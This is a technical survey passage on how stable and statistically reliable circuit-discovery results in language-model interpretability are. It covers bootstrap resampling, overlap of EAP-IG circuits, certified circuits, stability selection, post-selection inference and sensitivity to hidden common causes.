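Suppose a hidden component Z influences both X and Y with a coefficient of 0.6, all three have variance 1, and X comes before Y but has no effect on it. X and Y then have a correlation of 0.36. With 1,000 prompts, a test at the 5% level draws an arrow from X to Y whenever the measured correlation exceeds 0.062. The correlation in a bootstrap sample typically differs from 0.36 by about 0.04, so the false arrow appears in practically every sample. With more prompts, it would appear even more consistently.

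Low edge frequencies can also mislead. Two unrelated components get an arrow in 5% of fresh samples, but in about 17% of bootstrap samples on average, because each bootstrap sample adds its own sampling error to the error in the original data. In the smoking example, a large effect of 0.72 leaves a correlation of 0.009, so the expected bootstrap frequency with 1,000 samples is also about 17%. Edge frequencies can't distinguish this effect from no effect.

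### How much circuits change

Most published resampling studies concern circuits that researchers found through interventions or approximations of them. The 2003 theorem doesn't apply to these circuits, so any instability in them must have other causes.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) generated 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task. They ran EAP-IG, the gradient-based approximation to patching, on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives the average overlap between pairs of circuits.

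| Model | Completing names | Subject–verb agreement | Naming a later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | not listed |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

An overlap of 0.33 means that two 20-edge circuits share about ten edges. The overall average was 0.56, below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

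Oddly, circuits changed less when the researchers generated new datasets (0.79) or paraphrased the prompts (0.80) than when they resampled the same data. The comparison may not be fair. For Llama-3.2-1B on name completion, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, while those from new datasets disagreed on only 15%. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large gap, so the runs probably differed in some other way, such as circuit size or the size of the original dataset.

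#### Sources of the changes

Méloux and colleagues traced part of the instability to differences between prompts. They patched every edge of GPT-2 small exactly and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. EAP, the simplest gradient approximation, often raised the standard deviation above the mean.

Averaging should remove most of this variation. Even if the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 1,000 prompts has a standard error of only about 3% of the mean. But a circuit contains only the edges with the highest scores, so small errors can change which edges it includes. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.101 and 0.100, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. If their errors are independent, averages over 1,000 prompts will rank them correctly only about 59% of the time. If the cut-off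 falls between them, the circuit includes one or the other almost at random.

Better approximations make circuits somewhat more consistent across subsamples. EAP-IG moves the input in steps from the altered prompt to the original, averages an edge's gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the total change in activation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead multiply each step's gradient by the change in that step, which matters when an activation changes mostly in one part of the path. They compared circuits from four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, using four models and three tasks. Circuits from their method overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG.

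The choice of method can matter more than the data. When Méloux and colleagues varied the settings for the task of naming a later year in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one circuit had an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares EAP-IG with another attribution method across five models and six tasks. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks.

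A stable circuit may not be informative. For a typical model and task, 89% of the components in a single prompt's circuit belonged to the task's shared circuit. But disabling the shared circuit harmed the task barely more than disabling another task's. The shared components were largely MLP blocks that the model uses for everything. Circuits of single neurons were more specific to their tasks, but their typical reuse was only 4%.

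Unstable edges sometimes make little practical difference. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering vectors from circuits in Gemma-2-2B. Edges from two resamples had an overlap of 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.97 because each vector averages over many features. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence for any particular edge.

#### Different kinds of prompt

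Wu and colleagues also computed a circuit for each prompt separately. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

Resampling can conceal differences in how a model handles different prompts. If the model uses one circuit for half the prompts and another for the rest, a graph averaged over all of them may include both circuits in every resample. That graph is stable but doesn't describe how the model handles any single prompt.

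Other studies found more in common between prompts:

- *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give an instruction with prompts that give examples. On average, the two styles shared 73% of a certain type of attention head.
- *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording an instruction changed the edges about as much as resampling the data did. Renaming the prompt's field labels as well reduced the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points.
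- *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-2 small's name-completion circuits form two clusters, depending on the order of the names. Gemma's circuits depended on finer details of the prompt.

These results are compatible, because two circuits can use the same heads and connect them differently.

#### Certified stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn resampling into a formal guarantee. They delete each prompt with probability p, run any discovery algorithm on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component or edge enters the circuit if the share of runs that include it is reliably above a threshold τ. With 99.9% confidence, this decision stays the same for every dataset that differs from the original by at most

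r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

insertions, deletions or substitutions. For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. Larger datasets allow more deletion, and the largest r they report is 59. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched EAP-IG's best accuracy with 38% to 75% fewer edges.

The guarantee works with any algorithm, including one that uses only recorded activations. In the example with the hidden Z, deleting 60% of the 1,000 prompts leaves about 400. The correlation of 0.36 is still far above the cut-off, so the method would certify the false arrow.

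### Error control for observational graphs

*Stability selection*, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, adds an error bound to edge frequencies. The researcher fits a sparse regression to many random halves of the data and keeps the predictors that it selects in more than a share π of them. If each fit selects q of p candidates on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

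q² / ((2π − 1)p).

For 1,000 earlier components, 20 selections per fit and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.5.

The bound assumes that the method is no worse than guessing and that all irrelevant components are equally likely to be selected. Activations may well violate the second condition. In the earlier example where w is correlated with both true causes of y, the Lasso selects w however much data there is, so it would select w in nearly every half of a large dataset. A selection is "false" here only if the component doesn't help predict y given the other recorded components, so a component that stands in for a hidden common cause counts as a correct selection.

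Estimating the strength of arrows from the same data used to select them causes a further problem. Among 64 unrelated features there are 2,016 pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level finds about 100 of them correlated. Ordinary 95% intervals computed for those 100 pairs from the same data all exclude the true value of zero, because the pairs were selected for having correlations significantly different from zero. Gradu, Zrnic and colleagues (2022) simulated this problem in *Valid Inference After Causal Discovery*, using unrelated normal variables and a greedy search. With ten variables, the intervals missed the true value more than 5% of the time even with 10,000 samples.

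Their solution is to add random noise to the graphs' scores before choosing the best one, which limits how much the choice can depend on chance patterns in the data. For a noise setting ε, where smaller values mean more noise, they compute the intervals at the stricter error level

α̃ = (α − γ) exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n log(2/γ)/2)),

where γ is any number between 0 and α. With n = 1,000, ε = 0.01, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, α̃ is about 0.023. A 97.7% interval then has the coverage that the researcher wanted from a 95% interval. The cost is a less accurate graph.

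Gradu and colleagues found that this method worked better than splitting the data when there were many variables relative to the sample size. For a language model, however, new prompts are easy to obtain, so a researcher can infer the graph from one set of prompts and estimate effects from another.

Both approaches give valid intervals for the effect as the chosen graph defines it, even if the graph is wrong. In the example with the hidden Z, the interval would be centred near 0.36, the correct regression coefficient, although X has no effect on Y.

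### Confidence sets for the causal order

Uncertainty about a graph often comes from uncertainty about the order of its variables. *Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) describes a method that returns every order the data don't rule out. The method assumes that each variable is a function of its parents plus noise, and that the noise terms are independent of one another. For each possible order, it regresses every variable on those before it and, as in LiNGAM, checks whether the residuals depend on the predictors. With enough data, the set of orders that pass contains any given correct order with at least the chosen probability.

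In an example with stock returns for 12 industries, the set contained about 10,600 of the 479 million possible orders. Utilities came first in every order in the set. A standard algorithm's best order put manufacturing before chemicals, which implies that chemicals have no effect on manufacturing. The 90% confidence set for that effect contained zero and the ranges 0.27 to 0.41 and 0.98 to 1.09.

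If relations are linear and the noise is normal, the residuals pass in every order, so the set stays valid but rules out no order. An empty set means that the model doesn't fit. For a graph of features from one layer, an empty set could warn of hidden common causes, which make the noise terms dependent, but it would miss some because they look exactly like a direct effect. For graphs across layers, the architecture already gives the order.

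### Agreement between subsets of variables

Resampling prompts leaves the variables unchanged. Faller, Vankadara and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Compatibility*, instead run an algorithm on overlapping sets of variables and check whether a single causal model could produce all the resulting graphs. A linear version of their main example uses

X = A + e₁,  Y = X − A + B + e₂,

where A, B, e₁ and e₂ are independent. The two paths from A to Y cancel, so A and Y are independent.

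1. Run PC on X, Y and B. X and B are independent, and both are related to Y, so PC infers a collider at Y and draws X → Y.
2. Run PC on X, Y and A. Now A and Y are independent, and both are related to X, so PC infers a collider at X and draws Y → X.

The graphs contradict each other, which shows that PC's assumptions are violated. Bootstrapping either set alone would not reveal this, because nearly every resample would give the same result.

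Faller and colleagues prove that contradictions between graphs inferred from different subsets of variables disappear with enough data if every subset meets the algorithm's assumptions. In their experiments, graphs with more contradictions also tended to have more wrong edges. But agreement doesn't prove that the graphs are right. An algorithm that sorts variables by some fixed criterion, connects every pair in that order, and allows a hidden common cause for each pair will always produce graphs that agree.

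When the layer order is known, arrows can't reverse, but a researcher can still check how much an estimate changes when a component is left out. In the example of two heads that nearly cancel, omitting head A changes head B's estimated effect from 1 to −0.04. Such a large change suggests that components that weren't recorded could matter just as much.

### How strong a hidden cause must be

*Sensitivity analysis* accepts that there may be a hidden common cause and asks how strong it would have to be to explain an arrow away. Suppose X and Y have a partial correlation of 0.36 given the recorded components. By the formula for partial correlations, also conditioning on a hidden Z reduces this to zero if

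ρ_XZ × ρ_YZ = 0.36,

where both correlations are also conditional on the recorded components. If Z is equally related to X and Y, each correlation must be 0.6, so Z must account for 36% of the remaining variance of each. If Z accounts for 80% of the remaining variance of X, 16% for Y is enough. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% interval for the partial correlation runs from about 0.31 to 0.41, so a Z that accounts for 31% of each is also compatible with the data.

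Even if a single hidden component that strong seems implausible, many weak ones can have the same effect. A hundred independent components also produce a correlation of 0.36 between X and Y if each has a correlation of 0.06 with both. A graph of selected features in a transformer may well omit that many.

An arrow with a large coefficient isn't necessarily robust. In the two-head example, a hidden cause that accounts for only 10% of the remaining variance in head B and in the output is enough to conceal head B's entire effect.

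In epidemiology, researchers can sometimes argue that no unmeasured factor is likely to be strong enough to explain the association between X and Y. In a neural network, the omitted parts of the network and prompt are certainly strong enough, because they account for all the variance that the measured variables leave unexplained. Researchers therefore have to argue that the omitted parts affecting X are largely unrelated to those affecting Y.

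### Consistency with the 2003 theorem

None of these methods contradicts the proof that no confidence interval for an effect can be both valid and informative when there may be a hidden common cause. Edge frequencies, stability selection and the intervals of Gradu and colleagues account only for sampling error. The confidence sets for causal orders assume independent noise terms, which excludes hidden common causes. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* also notes that the guarantee for these sets is only pointwise. Contradictions between subsets can refute an algorithm's assumptions but don't give an interval.

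Sensitivity analysis gives an interval for the effect, whose width depends on the assumed strength of the hidden cause. In the smoking example, the covariance of X and Y is b + ac, where b is the effect and ac is the contribution of the hidden cause. If the covariance is 0.36 and the researcher assumes that ac is between −0.2 and 0.2, the effect is between 0.16 and 0.56. Without a limit on ac, the data are compatible with any effect that a hidden cause could offset, as the theorem implies.

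Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, prove that if two models fit the observations perfectly but disagree about some share of the possible interventions, any method that uses only observations has a worst-case error of at least half that share. More data of the same kind doesn't help if the models differ only in situations that never occur naturally. For example, the researchers trained image classifiers on coloured digits whose ink colour always matched the digit's size. The classifiers made no errors on new images of this kind, but when the researchers edited a single digit, the answers disagreed with its shape 26% of the time.

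Their solution is to list candidate models, run an intervention on which the candidates disagree, discard those that predicted it wrongly, and repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention. This took an average of 13.6 interventions per image. If the true model was on the list, the remaining candidates are guaranteed to predict every permitted intervention correctly. The guarantee could fail without warning when a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the failed guarantees.
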